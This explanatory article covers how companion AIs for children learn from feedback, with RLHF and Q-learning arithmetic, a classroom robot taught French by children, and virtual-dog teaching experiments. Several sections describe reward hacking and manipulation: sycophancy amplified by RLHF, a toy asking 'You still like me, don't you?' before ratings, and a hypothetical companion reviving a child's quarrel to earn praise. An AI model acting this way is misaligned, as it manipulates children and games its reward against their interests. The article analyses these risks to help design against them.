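# What a companion AI learns when children give it feedback

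## How a companion AI learns from feedback, and three ways it can go wrong

A companion AI is a chatbot, toy or robot meant for continuing social contact with its user. Examples include phone apps that play a friend or a fictional character, soft toys that speak using a language model, and social robots. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (Akalin and Loutfi, 2021) defines social robots as embodied agents that can interact and communicate with people. In the home trial of *ELLA* (2026), a storytelling robot for young children, the children used the robot on about six of the eight days their families had it, for a total of 1.4 hours each.

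Some companion AIs don't change after release. Others adjust themselves during use, or their makers retrain them on records of use, and in both cases the system learns from the child's reactions. Children's feedback is unusual because a six-year-old can be delighted by a wrong answer, bored by a right one, and tired of something she loved the day before. What a system learns from her depends on how it collects her reactions and what it calculates from them.

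### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is a person's deliberate judgement of the system, such as a button press, a star rating or spoken praise. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) surveys systems that accept it as a number between −1 and 1, a plain "correct" or "wrong", or a word like "Bravo!". These systems receive the feedback through buttons, speech or gestures.

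Implicit feedback is behaviour that designers treat as a judgement, though the child may not have meant it as one. Examples include smiling, glancing away, how long a child talks, and coming back the next day. Children give a lot of it. *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026) reviews research in which some children repeated or reworded a question when a conversational agent failed them, and others chose their next question based on how accurate they thought the last answer was. A designer could log any of this behaviour as a positive or negative rating of the answer.

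Explicit feedback is easier to interpret but tends to decline over time. Akalin and Loutfi report that people who train robots give less of it as learning goes on, out of boredom or fatigue, and that they reward more than they punish. Implicit feedback takes no effort from the child, but someone has to interpret it. A long conversation may be a sign of delight, of loneliness, or of a toy that keeps mishearing the child.

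### Learning one action at a time

A learning system's reward is the number its training is designed to increase. Its policy is its rule for choosing what to do or say in each situation. The child's feedback is itself the reward in the most direct setup. In *Robots and Children that Learn Together* (2025), for example, a child marks each of a robot's answers as correct or incorrect, and the software records +1 or −1.

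A system of this kind keeps an estimated value, Q, for each action in each situation. After feedback f it moves the estimate part of the way towards f:

new Q = old Q + α(f − old Q)

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. Suppose α is 0.2 and a toy can respond to a sad child either by telling a joke or by asking what happened. Both responses start with a value of 0. The child laughs at the joke and presses the happy button, which raises the joke's value to 0.2, and a second press raises it to 0.36. If the toy uses softmax, a common rule that makes the chance of each action proportional to e^Q, it now tells the joke 59% of the time, up from 50% at the start.

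In the formula above, feedback applies only to the last action. Najar and Chetouani also set out the standard form of Q-learning, where the update includes the estimated value of the situation the action leads to. With this form, a companion can credit an action that gets no reward itself but makes the child more likely to reward the next one.

### Learning through a reward model

A language model can produce far too many sentences for people to score each one, so developers usually use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes the steps. People rank or compare several outputs for the same prompt. Developers, who may first combine the rankings, use them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate new answers. They then fine-tune the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly.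 Nobody can write down a formula for what people want from an answer, so developers use preference data, which Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* as a proxy for it.

The link between choices and scores is usually the Bradley–Terry model. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores rA and rB, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(rA − rB), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

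The predicted split depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores predict an even split, and if A scores 1.39 higher than B, the formula predicts that 80% of raters will choose A. Training uses the formula in reverse, so if 80% of raters chose A, it sets the gap to about 1.39.

The final stage raises the probability of high-scoring answers but applies a penalty, of strength λ, for departing from the original model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), which writes the penalty strength as 1/β, gives the ideal solution: the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/λ). This multiplies the odds of A against B by e^((rA − rB)/λ). With λ at 0.5, a score gap of 1.39 multiplies those odds by about sixteen. A mild preference among raters can therefore lead the model to give the preferred kind of answer almost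 every time.

### One child or many

The direct route suits adaptation to a single user because it can learn a separate policy for each person, which Akalin and Loutfi count among its main advantages. RLHF normally pools many people's judgements into one model for everyone. Those judgements can be implicit. Chai Research, which runs a companion-chatbot app, fits its reward model to "pseudo labels" derived from user behaviour instead of manual annotations. A product can also combine the two approaches by giving one shared model a memory of each child's earlier sessions.

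Whether a toy learns from one child or from many determines who is affected by bad feedback. If it learns from one child, her unusual feedback affects only her own toy, but no other feedback dilutes it. In a pool of a million users, her unusual feedback has almost no effect, but any bias that most children share affects every child's toy, including the toys of children who don't share it.

Pooling also averages over disagreement. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed what 1,500 respondents in 75 countries asked of an AI system in their own words. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, but respondents meant different things by it. Fewer than a quarter asked for each of the other values. A pairwise choice records neither the reason for a preference nor its strength. The study's respondents were paid survey-takers, and a pool of children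 aged four to twelve would presumably be at least as mixed.

### What random error does

Random error means mistakes that point in no particular direction: a slip of the finger, a misread question, a button pressed for fun. Say that a share p of children truly prefer answer A, and that a fraction e of all labels come out reversed. The observed votes for A are the true ones that survive, p(1 − e), plus the votes for B that flipped, (1 − p)e. Together they make

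observed rate = (1 − 2e)p + e

With p = 0.8 and e = 0.25, the observed rate is 0.65. The learned gap shrinks from 1.39 to 0.62, but A stays ahead.

| Share of labels flipped | Observed preference for A | Learned gap | Comparisons needed for the same confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.39 | 1× |
| 0.10 | 0.74 | 1.05 | 1.9× |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 5.7× |
| 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 38.5× |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | no number is enough |

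The last column follows from the ordinary sampling formula. Careless raters increase the amount of data a developer needs, but more data can make up for their errors as long as they are right more often than wrong. A developer who knows the flip rate e can also undo the shrinkage: (0.65 − 0.25)/0.5 gives back 0.8. One of the existing methods that *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) uses for comparison, rDPO, builds such a flip rate into the training objective. This helps only if the flip rate is roughly right, and for children that rate has to be measured. The next section gives some figures from a classroom robot.

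A toy that learns from one child has less protection against wrong presses. An error rate that only slows learning in a large pooled system makes the toy's values swing sharply. If an action deserves +1 every time but gets −1 one time in four, its average feedback is 0.5, and its value stays around there. But with α at 0.2, a single wrong press lowers that value from 0.5 to 0.2.

### What systematic bias does

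Systematic bias shifts raters' choices in one direction. Suppose a child says that 7 + 5 is 13, and raters compare answer A, "Nearly, count again", with answer B, "Brilliant!" Without bias, they would choose A 80% of the time, which puts B's score 1.39 below A's. If the pleasure of hearing B adds a constant b to its score, then with b = 1, B is only 0.39 below A and wins 40% of comparisons. With b = 2, B is 0.61 above A and wins 65%. The reward model now ranks B higher, even though it describes the raters' choices correctly. Ten times more data from the same raters would only make the estimate of 0.61 more precise.

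A child who loves everything does no such damage in a pairwise comparison, because the bias adds the same amount to both scores and cancels out. But on the direct route, if every action earns praise, the first one the toy happens to try rises above the untried alternatives, and a toy that mostly picks its highest-valued action will keep repeating it.

Small biases in feedback also matter. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) works through a hypothetical case in which strain on paid annotators moves an even split to 53 against 47. The learned gap changes by only 0.12, but the final training stage multiplies the odds by e^(0.12/λ), which is a factor of 3.3 with a loose penalty of λ = 0.1. The paper also shows why the number of raters can overstate how much information the data contains. If 1,000 raters come in groups of 200 whose judgements correlate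 at 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent people. Five schools of 200 pupils would be grouped in the same way, though nobody has measured the correlation among RLHF annotators or schoolchildren.

Sycophancy is an important bias that means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests. Shapira and colleagues study the narrower case of agreeing with a user's false belief. Assuming unlimited data, they prove that weak optimisation makes a model more likely to agree whenever raters' choices between agreeing and correcting answers favour agreement on average, measured in log-odds. They then used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers per prompt. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Selecting answers by reward increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the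 rest, consistent with the theory.

Their most relevant idea for children is a conjecture that if part of the bias comes from raters who share the user's mistake, it should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply. In ordinary RLHF a paid stranger can do the rating, but when a companion learns from its user, the child who believes that 7 + 5 is 13 also rates the reply.

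Random and systematic inconsistency can be hard to tell apart in real feedback. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that annotators' inconsistency was systematically skewed in two datasets. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Children's contradictions may therefore not average out, even if they look like noise.

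### Indulgence, inconsistency and exploitation

Indulgence is drift towards whatever pleases the child now, whether or not it is good for the child. Systematic bias is its natural cause, and when it appears in what the system says, it is called sycophancy. To detect it, a researcher needs situations in which the pleasing response differs from the good one, such as when a child gets a sum wrong or begs for one more story at midnight. The evidence for indulgence is that the pleasing response becomes more frequent with training while an independent measure, such as the child's learning or the blind judgement of specialists, stays flat or falls. Rising satisfaction alone does not show indulgence, because satisfaction would also rise if the companion had really improved.

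An experiment on a dinosaur-shaped robot for children aged two to ten shows what such a split can look like. In *DinoCompanion*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) trained the robot's language model to maximize a preference score minus a weighted risk score. When they set the risk weight to zero, the model's benchmark average rose from 57.15 to 60.42, but its detection of risks to the child's attachment collapsed. The scores came from adult annotators, so the result is evidence about the training objective, not about what children like.

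Inconsistency is drift towards unstable or arbitrary behaviour caused by contradictory feedback, as with the jumpy toy. When feedback is pooled from many children, the same contradictions tend to produce small reward gaps, so the model barely changes. Inconsistency is therefore mainly a danger for systems that learn from one child or a few. Researchers can test for it by randomly splitting one child's feedback in half, training a copy of the system on each half, and putting both copies in the same situations. If the copies behave differently, the difference comes from noise. A change in the system's behaviour is not enough to show inconsistency, because the child may have changed.

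Exploitation is drift towards influencing the child to get better feedback. An indulgent toy gives in to the child's existing wishes, whereas an exploitative one tries to change her response, for example by sulking when she says goodbye or asking "You still like me, don't you?" just before the rating screen appears. The toy doesn't need a motive to do this. If the question raises the next rating, the update formula raises the value assigned to asking it, and a system that also credits later rewards can learn to start influencing the child several turns before the rating. Signs of exploitation are a rise in ratings that blind judges cannot explain by better answers, together with tactics that appear mostly with the children on whom they work.

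### The missing experiment

The straightforward way to find out which drift occurs would be to train a language-model companion on children's ratings of it and watch how it changes. Searches up to December 2026 found no published study that has done this.

Several studies come close to using children's feedback, but other people made the judgments. Wang and colleagues recorded 128 pairs of caregivers and children. Annotators scored the clips for preference and risk, and a panel of twelve specialists checked them. In *Child-Centric Robot Dialogue Systems* (2024), Kim, Lym and colleagues used the speech of 50 children aged five to seven who had a robot at home for four days. They fine-tuned a language model on cases where its output differed from human judgments about whether a child's answer fitted the robot's question. For *YouthSafe* (2025), researchers gathered chatbot logs from 15 people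 aged 13 to 21 and labelled the risks themselves.

When children did give ratings, researchers used them to evaluate a finished system, not to train a model. In *Xpress* (2025), eight children aged seven to eleven scored a storytelling robot on a row of smiley faces, and in *ELLA*, eight of nine children said they liked or loved the robot. *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?* (2026) reverses the roles, training child-like language models on rewards patterned after caregivers' responses.

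The evidence therefore has to come from cases that each lack part of the experiment. Some robots have learned from children, but only on narrow tasks and without a language model. Psychologists have measured how children praise, rate and change their minds, but no system was learning from the children. Language models have learned from approval on a large scale, but the approval came from adults or simulated users. The robots come closest to the direct route described above. In one classroom, the pupils' task was to teach a robot French.

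## A classroom robot taught French by eight- and nine-year-olds

In *Robots and Children that Learn Together*, pupils at a UK primary school taught French to JD, a small humanoid robot with a childlike voice. The researchers recruited 58 children aged eight and nine and analysed data from 53. They excluded one child who scored zero on the first test and lost other children's data to technical faults and mistyped ID codes. Several robots worked in the classroom at once, each with one child, and no hidden operator controlled them.

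Each child taught the robot one of two games and practised the other alone on a tablet, so both games had a comparison group. In the vocabulary game, the robot had to choose the French word for "head", "hand", "foot", "belly" or "eye" from three options. In the grammar game, it had to classify a French noun as masculine, feminine or plural from its determiner, the small word in front of it (*le*, *la*, *un*, *une*, *les* or *des*). *Teachable Robots for Education*, the doctoral thesis of the study's lead researcher (Tarakli, 2025), lists 29 children who taught vocabulary and 22 who taught grammar.

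Each game had 15 rounds. In each round, a question appeared on a tablet, the robot answered, and the child pressed a button for "right" or "wrong". The robot's eyes turned green or red to acknowledge the feedback. If the child did nothing for ten seconds, the robot prompted her, and after another fifteen seconds it suggested the help button.

### How the robot learned

The learning method comes from *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008). The program learns to predict how its human trainer will judge each action, then takes the action with the best predicted judgment. People used this method to train a Tetris player that cleared more than 50 lines on average by its third game.

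The classroom version stores its predictions in a table, with one number, Q, for each pairing of a question with an answer. The table has 15 numbers for the vocabulary game and 18 for the grammar game. The robot picks the answer with the highest number, but all the numbers start at 0, so it begins by guessing. After each button press, it updates the number for the answer it has just given, using the joke-telling toy's formula from the previous section, with +1 for "right" and −1 for "wrong". The software resets every number to 0 before the next child begins, so the robot learns from only one child at a time.

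### How accurate the children were

Children judged the robot's answers correctly 89% of the time in the vocabulary game (standard deviation 0.13) and 74% of the time in the grammar game (standard deviation 0.29). In the previous section's terms, they reversed 11% and 26% of the labels. A developer correcting for children's errors would therefore need a separate error rate for each task, even for children in the same class. Tarakli, Vinanzi and Di Nuovo (2025) reanalysed the data in *Gender Differences in Learning-by-Teaching a Social Robot* and found no significant difference in accuracy between boys and girls.

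To see what these figures mean for the robot, suppose that a child judges each answer correctly with probability p. A right answer then earns +1 with probability p and −1 with probability 1 − p, so its average feedback is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

The update rule pulls Q towards this average. At the children's mean accuracy, the value of a right answer tends towards 0.78 in vocabulary and 0.48 in grammar, and the value of a wrong answer tends towards −0.78 and −0.48. The children's mistakes bring the two values closer together, but the right answer still has the higher value as long as p is above 0.5.

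Those are long-run values, but there were only 15 rounds, with each vocabulary question coming up about three times and each determiner two or three times. However, a robot that always picks the answer with the highest value doesn't need its values to settle. If it breaks ties at random, its second answer to a question is right with probability 2p/3 and its third with probability p² + p(1 − p)/3, for any learning rate between 0 and 1.

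| Child's accuracy p | Long-run value of a right answer | Long-run value of a wrong answer | Robot right on second try | Robot right on third try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 67% | 100% |
| 0.89 (vocabulary mean) | 0.78 | −0.78 | 59% | 82% |
| 0.74 (grammar mean) | 0.48 | −0.48 | 49% | 61% |
| 0.50 (random pressing) | 0 | 0 | 33% | 33% |
| 0.28 | −0.44 | 0.44 | 19% | 15% |

The robot is right a third of the time on its first try. With a perfect teacher, it reaches the right answer by the third try, after ruling out the other two. These percentages are predictions from the update rule because the researchers published the children's accuracy but not the robots' final scores. They suggest that, in a single session, a typical child teaching vocabulary produced a fairly good pupil, while a typical child teaching grammar produced a mediocre one.

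### The children behind the grammar average

The average is a poor guide to individual children in the grammar game. If all 22 had been equally good judges, luck over 15 rounds would have given their scores a standard deviation of about 0.11. It was 0.29, so the children did differ in how well they judged. In vocabulary, luck alone would give 0.08, not far below the observed 0.13.

At least one grammar teacher must have scored below 0.5, because if all 22 had scored between 0.5 and 1 with a mean of 0.74, the standard deviation could not have exceeded 0.26. The published figures don't show how many scored below 0.5, but sixteen children at 0.91 and six at 0.28 would produce almost the same mean and spread. In that case, most robots would have had excellent teachers, and six would have ended up worse than when they were guessing. If the same judgements had trained one shared robot, the sixteen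 good judges would have outvoted the other six, as long as the six didn't cast most of the votes on any one question.

A score far below 0.5 is unlikely to come from careless pressing, which would average 0.5. The child may have learned a rule backwards, misunderstood the buttons, or pressed "right" every time. Always pressing "right" makes the robot repeat its first guess to each question, and a third of those guesses are correct, so the child scores about 0.33. A child who always presses "wrong" sends the robot through all three options in turn and scores about 0.67. Neither child teaches the robot anything, but the second child's score is close to the grammar average.

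So the 0.5 threshold holds only if children make mistakes equally often on right and wrong answers. More generally, let a be the share of right answers that a child approves and b the share of wrong answers that she rejects. A right answer's value then tends towards 2a − 1 and a wrong answer's towards 1 − 2b, so the right answer ends up with the higher value when a + b is greater than 1. The researchers give one combined accuracy figure for each game, so we can't tell whether the children were biased towards approval. That bias would matter more in a companion AI, where approving is the friendly thing to do.

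Accuracy can also vary from question to question. A pupil who has *un* and *une* the wrong way round could judge the other four determiners correctly and still teach the robot the wrong gender for those two. More rounds would only reinforce the robot's mistake. Pupils in this classroom had a chance to notice the error because the tablet showed the correct answer after each verdict.

### What the children themselves learned

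The researchers mainly wanted to know whether teaching a robot helps the child who teaches it. They found some evidence that it does for vocabulary. Two weeks after the session, children who had taught the robot scored on average 0.90 points above their first test, while those who had practised on a tablet scored 1.70 points below theirs. The difference was statistically significant, though scores varied widely within both groups, with standard deviations of 3.9 and 4.8 points (which the paper labels as standard errors). The groups did not differ significantly immediately after the session.

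The robot made no significant difference to grammar learning at either point. Yet the researchers say in the paper's abstract that retention gains were significantly higher "especially on the grammar task", and they repeat the point in their conclusion. Their results don't support this, and in the thesis Tarakli attributes the significant retention gain to vocabulary alone. In grammar, children who taught the robot did rate themselves as more engaged and spent more time on the help panel than children with a tablet. Those who used the panel longer also tended to remember more.

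The claim that weaker pupils benefited most is also less certain than it seems. Among children who taught the robot, those with low first scores improved more than those with high ones. But low scorers have more room to improve, and a low first score is partly bad luck, so their scores tend to rise on a second test anyway. A more informative comparison is between weak pupils who taught the robot and weak pupils who used a tablet. Tarakli and Di Nuovo (2025) made this comparison for vocabulary in *Investigating the Impact of Learning-by-Teaching a Social Robot*. Immediately after the session, the pupils who taught the robot had gained 4.63 points and those who used a tablet had gained 0.92. Two weeks later, the figures were 2.38 and −0.08. Both differences favour the robot, but neither was statistically significant (p = 0.07 and 0.12).

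In the same analysis, the weaker pupils who taught the robot spent significantly more time on the help panel than the stronger ones. Some of the weaker pupils' feedback was presumably correct because they had looked up the answer.

### Why these conditions favour accurate feedback

About a quarter of the children's grammar verdicts were wrong, even though the setting made correct feedback unusually easy. Every question had exactly one right answer. The class had practised with the same buttons a week before the session, by teaching the robot the names of fruits, and their teacher had given a lesson on the material two days before. Tarakli and colleagues also note that the help button revealed the correct answer during the game.

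Noticing mistakes is a different task when nobody asks the child about each answer. Ceranic, Patel and colleagues (2025) had a robot read a book to 31 children aged six to eight and asked them to point out and correct its errors. Depending on the group, the robot made no mistakes, simple mistakes or mistakes targeted at the child. The groups identified different numbers of mistakes, partly because one group had none to find. Ordinary conversation with a companion is closer to this reading task than to the French quiz, because a child may not react to a false statement, and the companion's designer has to decide whether to count silence as approval.

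The French robot also could not get better feedback by pleasing the child. It could vary only which of three answers it gave. The researchers had fixed its voice, gestures and reactions in advance, so it could not learn that a compliment or a sad look made the child more likely to press "right". A language model can vary all of these. The classroom results are therefore evidence about random error and misunderstanding, but not about whether children's feedback leads to indulgence or exploitation.

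The small number of options also helped. In another experiment, Tarakli asked twelve adults to teach a robot to fetch a cube on a five-by-five grid and put it down in the right place. With 50 possible situations and six actions, the robot had 300 values to learn instead of 15 or 18. When the adults could only press "correct" or "incorrect", the robot improved slowly, mostly in the later of its eight attempts. When they could speak freely, a language model sorted their remarks into verdicts, corrections and suggestions for the next move, and the robot came close to expert performance within the first few attempts. A correction such as "you should have gone right" identifies the better move, which pressing "incorrect" does not. Tarakli thinks this approach would suit children, who naturally mix these kinds of advice, but she hasn't tested it with them yet.

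The classroom experiment is the only part of Tarakli's thesis that involved children. She chose button feedback partly because of an online study in which 138 adults aged 18 to 26 watched videos of robots learning. They rated a robot that learned from a person's evaluations as more responsive than one that was already trained. In another study, of 143 adults in Germany, people who trained a robot felt they had invested more in it than people who watched or had no part in the training, but they did not trust it more. Tarakli cautions that children may respond differently. Her last experiment, on a robot that reprocesses its experience offline, used simulated feedback.

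Children also spent less time with this robot than they would with a companion. Each session lasted about 20 minutes, and the whole intervention fitted into one morning. In vocabulary, the children's median time per round fell from 12.6 seconds in the first five rounds to 9.3 in the last five, and they almost stopped using the help panel. Tarakli interprets this as growing confidence, which is plausible over 15 rounds. With a toy that asks for feedback every day for months, the same changes could just as easily mean boredom.

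The wording of the question matters too. The children were asked whether an answer was correct, and they knew it could be checked. The same children also rated how much they had enjoyed the activity, and the average was between 4.2 and 4.3 stars out of five for both games, with or without the robot. Many companion products ask something closer to the question about enjoyment, or count praise as reward.

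## Virtual dogs and the way people hand out praise

Ho, Cushman and colleagues found in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019) that people mostly use rewards and punishments to signal whether the learner's last action was right. A designer who counts praise as reward assumes that people give it in amounts that make the desired behaviour earn the most reward, which adults don't seem to do. The distinction made no difference to the robot in *Robots and Children that Learn Together*, because each French question was independent of the others. It matters when one action leads to another, as it does in conversation.

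### Two ways to learn from "good dog"

A reward-maximising learner treats feedback as something to collect. It values an action by adding up the feedback it expects from that point on:

value = f₁ + γf₂ + γ²f₃ + …

Here f₁ is the feedback on the action itself, f₂ is the feedback on the next action, and so on, assuming the learner goes on to choose the most rewarding actions it can. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later feedback.

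An action-signalling learner treats feedback as evidence of what the teacher wants. It starts with a list of rules the teacher might have in mind and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule:

P(rule | feedback) ∝ P(feedback | rule) × P(rule)

Suppose a dog on a path considers two rules equally likely, "go forward" and "go back", and its owner praises right moves 90% of the time and wrong moves 10% of the time. After one "good dog" for a forward step, the probability of "go forward" is 90%, and after a second it is 98.8%. Further praise barely changes the probability, so a dog that learns this way gains almost nothing by going back to earn it again.

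### How a learner can profit from never arriving

A reward-maximising learner can gain a great deal by repeatedly undoing and redoing its progress. Suppose an owner gives a dog +1 for every step towards the house and −0.5 for every step away from it. A dog that steps back and then forward again ends up where it started, with a net gain of 0.5. Ho and colleagues call this kind of loop a "positive reward cycle". Ng, Harada and Russell had analysed such loops in 1999.

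Whether the dog ever goes in depends on γ. From the last tile before the door, entering earns 1 and ends the game. If V is the value of stepping back and forth forever, then V = −0.5 + γ + γ²V, which gives

V = (γ − 0.5)/(1 − γ²)

| Discount rate γ | Value of entering the house | Value of stepping back and forth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.11 |
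| 0.99 | 1 | 24.6 |

The dog never arrives if γ is above about 0.82. The owner can break the cycle by punishing each backward step with −1 or lower, or by rewarding only the arrival.

The same arithmetic applies to an imagined companion AI that a child praises whenever it comforts her. Once she has calmed down, the companion can say goodbye and earn a last +1, or it can mention the friend who wouldn't play with her, which earns a frown (−0.5) and another chance to comfort her (+1). With γ at 0.9, repeatedly reviving the quarrel is worth about twice as much as saying goodbye. The companion would be exploiting the child, even though she had praised it only for being kind.

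This example is hypothetical, and researchers have not observed it. It requires an algorithm that also credits actions for later rewards, and a child who punishes the upsetting remark less than she rewards the comfort.

### What people did with the dogs

Ho and colleagues tested whether people create such cycles on a three-by-three grid of tiles. A virtual dog started in the bottom left corner and had to reach a house in the top right by walking up two tiles and right two tiles, without entering a four-tile garden. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), an earlier conference paper by Ho, Littman and colleagues, explains that they chose dogs because people know them well but are unlikely to credit them with sophisticated thinking. If people expected any learner to simply collect treats, they would presumably expect it of a dog.

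In the first set of experiments, 39 adults recruited online watched 24 different dogs make one move each, which covered every possible move. They responded on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to treats (+1). They also judged whether a dog would prefer certain mixtures of punishment and reward to nothing at all, so the researchers could check whether a loop was profitable by each participant's own standards. A loop was profitable in this sense for 36 of the 39 participants. The longest loop, which runs up the path and back through the garden, earned an average of +1.20.

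Fifteen participants rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even one away from the house, which makes it even easier for the dog to collect rewards by going in loops. In a repeat with 80 people, half could use only physical rewards and punishments, and the other half could use only words. In the physical group, 36 of 40 people gave feedback that let the dog earn a net reward from at least one loop, as did 35 of 40 in the verbal group. The verbal result is more relevant to a companion AI, since a child can't give it physical rewards.

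In the second set, each person taught one dog whose improvement the researchers had programmed in advance. After two perfect days the dog walked the long loop, and 37 teachers gave it an average of +0.67 for doing so. Another 41 teachers saw seven perfect days before the loop, and their average was +0.19, which was not significantly different from zero. People therefore do gradually reduce their praise for a successful learner, but slowly, and they were still rewarding correct steps on the path at the end. This weakens the case for permanent cycles, at least where the learner first behaves well for a long time.

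The third set used learners that actually responded to feedback. In each of three experiments, 180 adults taught one of six algorithms, four reward-maximising and two action-signalling. The learner was a virtual dog in two of the experiments. In the other, it was Alex, a virtual four-year-old who had to reach the bathroom along a wooden floor without muddying a white carpet. The teachers could praise or scold him.

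People taught every type of learner to stay on the path, but they were much more successful at teaching the whole task to the action-signalling learners. The reward-maximising learners tended to linger on the path collecting praise. Simulated teachers who rewarded only arrival and punished missteps could train all six algorithms, so the task was not too hard. But the human teachers did not reduce their rewards when a learner exploited them. In the first of the three experiments, they gave larger rewards to algorithms that planned ahead than to those that learned by trial and error. In general, algorithms that were better at maximising reward were worse at learning what their teachers wanted.

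These results are strong evidence that adults don't design their feedback as incentives. They are weaker evidence that adults picture a learner who reasons about their intentions, because adults who just react to each step as good or bad would produce the same loops. Both explanations have the same consequence for a designer.

### Praise in advance, and praise for trying

An earlier experiment used a more complicated task and found other ways human feedback differs from the feedback an algorithm is designed for. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 adults to teach Sophie, a simulated robot, to bake a cake. Sophie had to mix flour and eggs in a bowl, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. Participants used a mouse to give feedback between −1 and +1, and could click on an object to show what the feedback was about.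 All but one of them succeeded in teaching Sophie the task.

On average, 69.8% of the rewards people gave Sophie were positive. The bias was already present in the first quarter of training, before Sophie had learned to behave correctly, so her success can't explain it. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people wanted to encourage her, or that they gave up on negative feedback because it had no visible effect. If each positive message counted as +1 and each negative message as −1, the average would be about +0.4 per message. A reward-maximising learner could then increase its total reward by prolonging the session in almost any way.

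Participants also rewarded actions that Sophie had not yet taken. Fifteen of the 18 gave positive feedback on the empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf, apparently to say "use this next". Sophie's algorithm could not treat a reward as a hint, so it credited the reward to her current situation and last action. If a child said "good robot!" to coax a toy into singing just after it had been shouting, the same kind of algorithm would credit the praise to the shouting.

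The teachers adapted as Sophie changed. Many tried clicking on objects, noticed that it made no difference and stopped. The teachers' feedback per action rose over the first three quarters of training, whereas feedback usually declines. In interviews, they said they had realised their feedback was working.

A learner can also influence how much feedback it gets. Knox, Glass and colleagues, in *How humans teach agents* (2012), had students train a Tetris player with two keys, one for good moves and one for bad. In one version, the program chose moves it rated as worse whenever the trainer gave feedback less often. Trainers of that version gave more feedback overall, though the effect on the program's final skill was unclear. The researchers had programmed this misbehaviour, but a companion rewarded for attention could learn it on its own.

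In their other experiment, 27 students knew they were teaching the program, while 30 believed they were only critiquing a recording. The two groups gave feedback about as often, and the program learned about as well from each. If the same is true of children, a child who doesn't know that her reactions train a toy will teach it much the same things as a child who does.

### Children as teachers

Studies of children as teachers mostly examine what the children learn, but some also record how the children treat the learner. In *Teaching social robots* (2025), researchers at the University of Waterloo asked 114 children aged eight to eleven to teach a small humanoid robot called Beta which planets, countries, provinces and cities various aliens came from. The children had a chart with the answers. A hidden operator controlled Beta using one of three scripts. In the first, Beta was always right.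 In the second, it made typical learner's mistakes, getting new material wrong and taught material right. In the third, it made as many mistakes but in an atypical pattern, getting new material right and taught material wrong.

When Beta made a mistake, 92% of the children always responded with some form of teaching. For each chance to teach, they averaged 1.35 basic acts, such as checking the chart, saying "yes" or "no", or nodding. They averaged only 0.26 advanced acts, which meant giving the right answer or explaining the rule. A companion that learned from children like these would often be told whether it was right but would get few explanations.

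Children also taught the robot more when it made mistakes. Their total was 1.31 teaching acts per opportunity with the faultless robot, 1.78 with the typical one and 1.72 with the atypical one. This parallels the Tetris result, and it is a problem for any design that counts attention as approval, because such a design would have rewarded Beta about a third more for getting answers wrong.

The children were fairly tolerant of mistakes. They rated how much Beta had learned on a scale from 1 to 5, and gave the typical robot 3.92 and the faultless one 3.80. Even the atypical robot, which kept failing on what they had just taught it, got 3.43. They did notice the pattern of errors, since their ratings of the two robots that made mistakes differed significantly, although the overall comparison of the three groups narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056).

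Yet the children who taught the atypical robot learned the most. They placed an average of 5.87 of eight aliens correctly in a final test, compared with 4.69 for children who taught the typical robot and 4.43 for those who taught the faultless one. The children were rating Beta's progress, not its usefulness to them. A learning system would receive only the ratings, so a designer who used them as reward would have steered Beta away from the behaviour that helped the children most.

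Children's tolerance for mistakes may depend on whether they are teaching or being taught. *Teaching social robots* also reviews experiments in which preschoolers trusted a robot less, and learned less from it, after it made mistakes. A companion that plays both pupil and expert could therefore get opposite reactions to the same error.

Children treat a robot differently from a younger child. In *Children’s learning-by-teaching with a social robot versus a younger child*, Pareto, Ekström and Serholt (2022) had ten Swedish pupils aged 12 and 13 teach a maths card game to a robot and to a nine- or ten-year-old on separate days. They analysed the videos of six tutors, so the numbers are a rough guide. While explaining things, the tutors made an average of 44 remarks or gestures to the younger child and fewer than six to the robot. The tutors chose cards without consulting the robot 88 times,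 but without consulting the child 16 times. They were also more inclined to praise the child or comment on progress.

The robot, by contrast, complimented or thanked its tutors 32 times, with lines such as "You are the best", compared with three times for the younger children. The researchers had written those lines and did not test whether flattery changed the feedback the robot got. They say the tutors gave short explanations partly because they knew the robot couldn't follow long ones.

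There is evidence that children, like Sophie's teachers, adapt to the learner, though in the Waterloo study it comes from comparing groups, not from watching individual children adjust. These studies did not test whether the other findings about adults also hold for children. No child did the path task, and adults taught the virtual Alex, so it is unknown whether children's praise contains positive reward cycles. The Waterloo researchers counted "yes" and "no" together, so we can't tell from their figures whether children praise more than they criticise. Neither they nor Pareto and colleagues looked for praise given in advance.

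### A learner that reads praise as a signal

Positive reward cycles arise only if the learner adds up praise over time, so a designer can remove them by changing the learner. The action-signalling algorithms avoided them in the dog experiments. Ho and colleagues also cite two earlier machine-learning studies in which people found machines easier to teach if the machines treated feedback as a signal.

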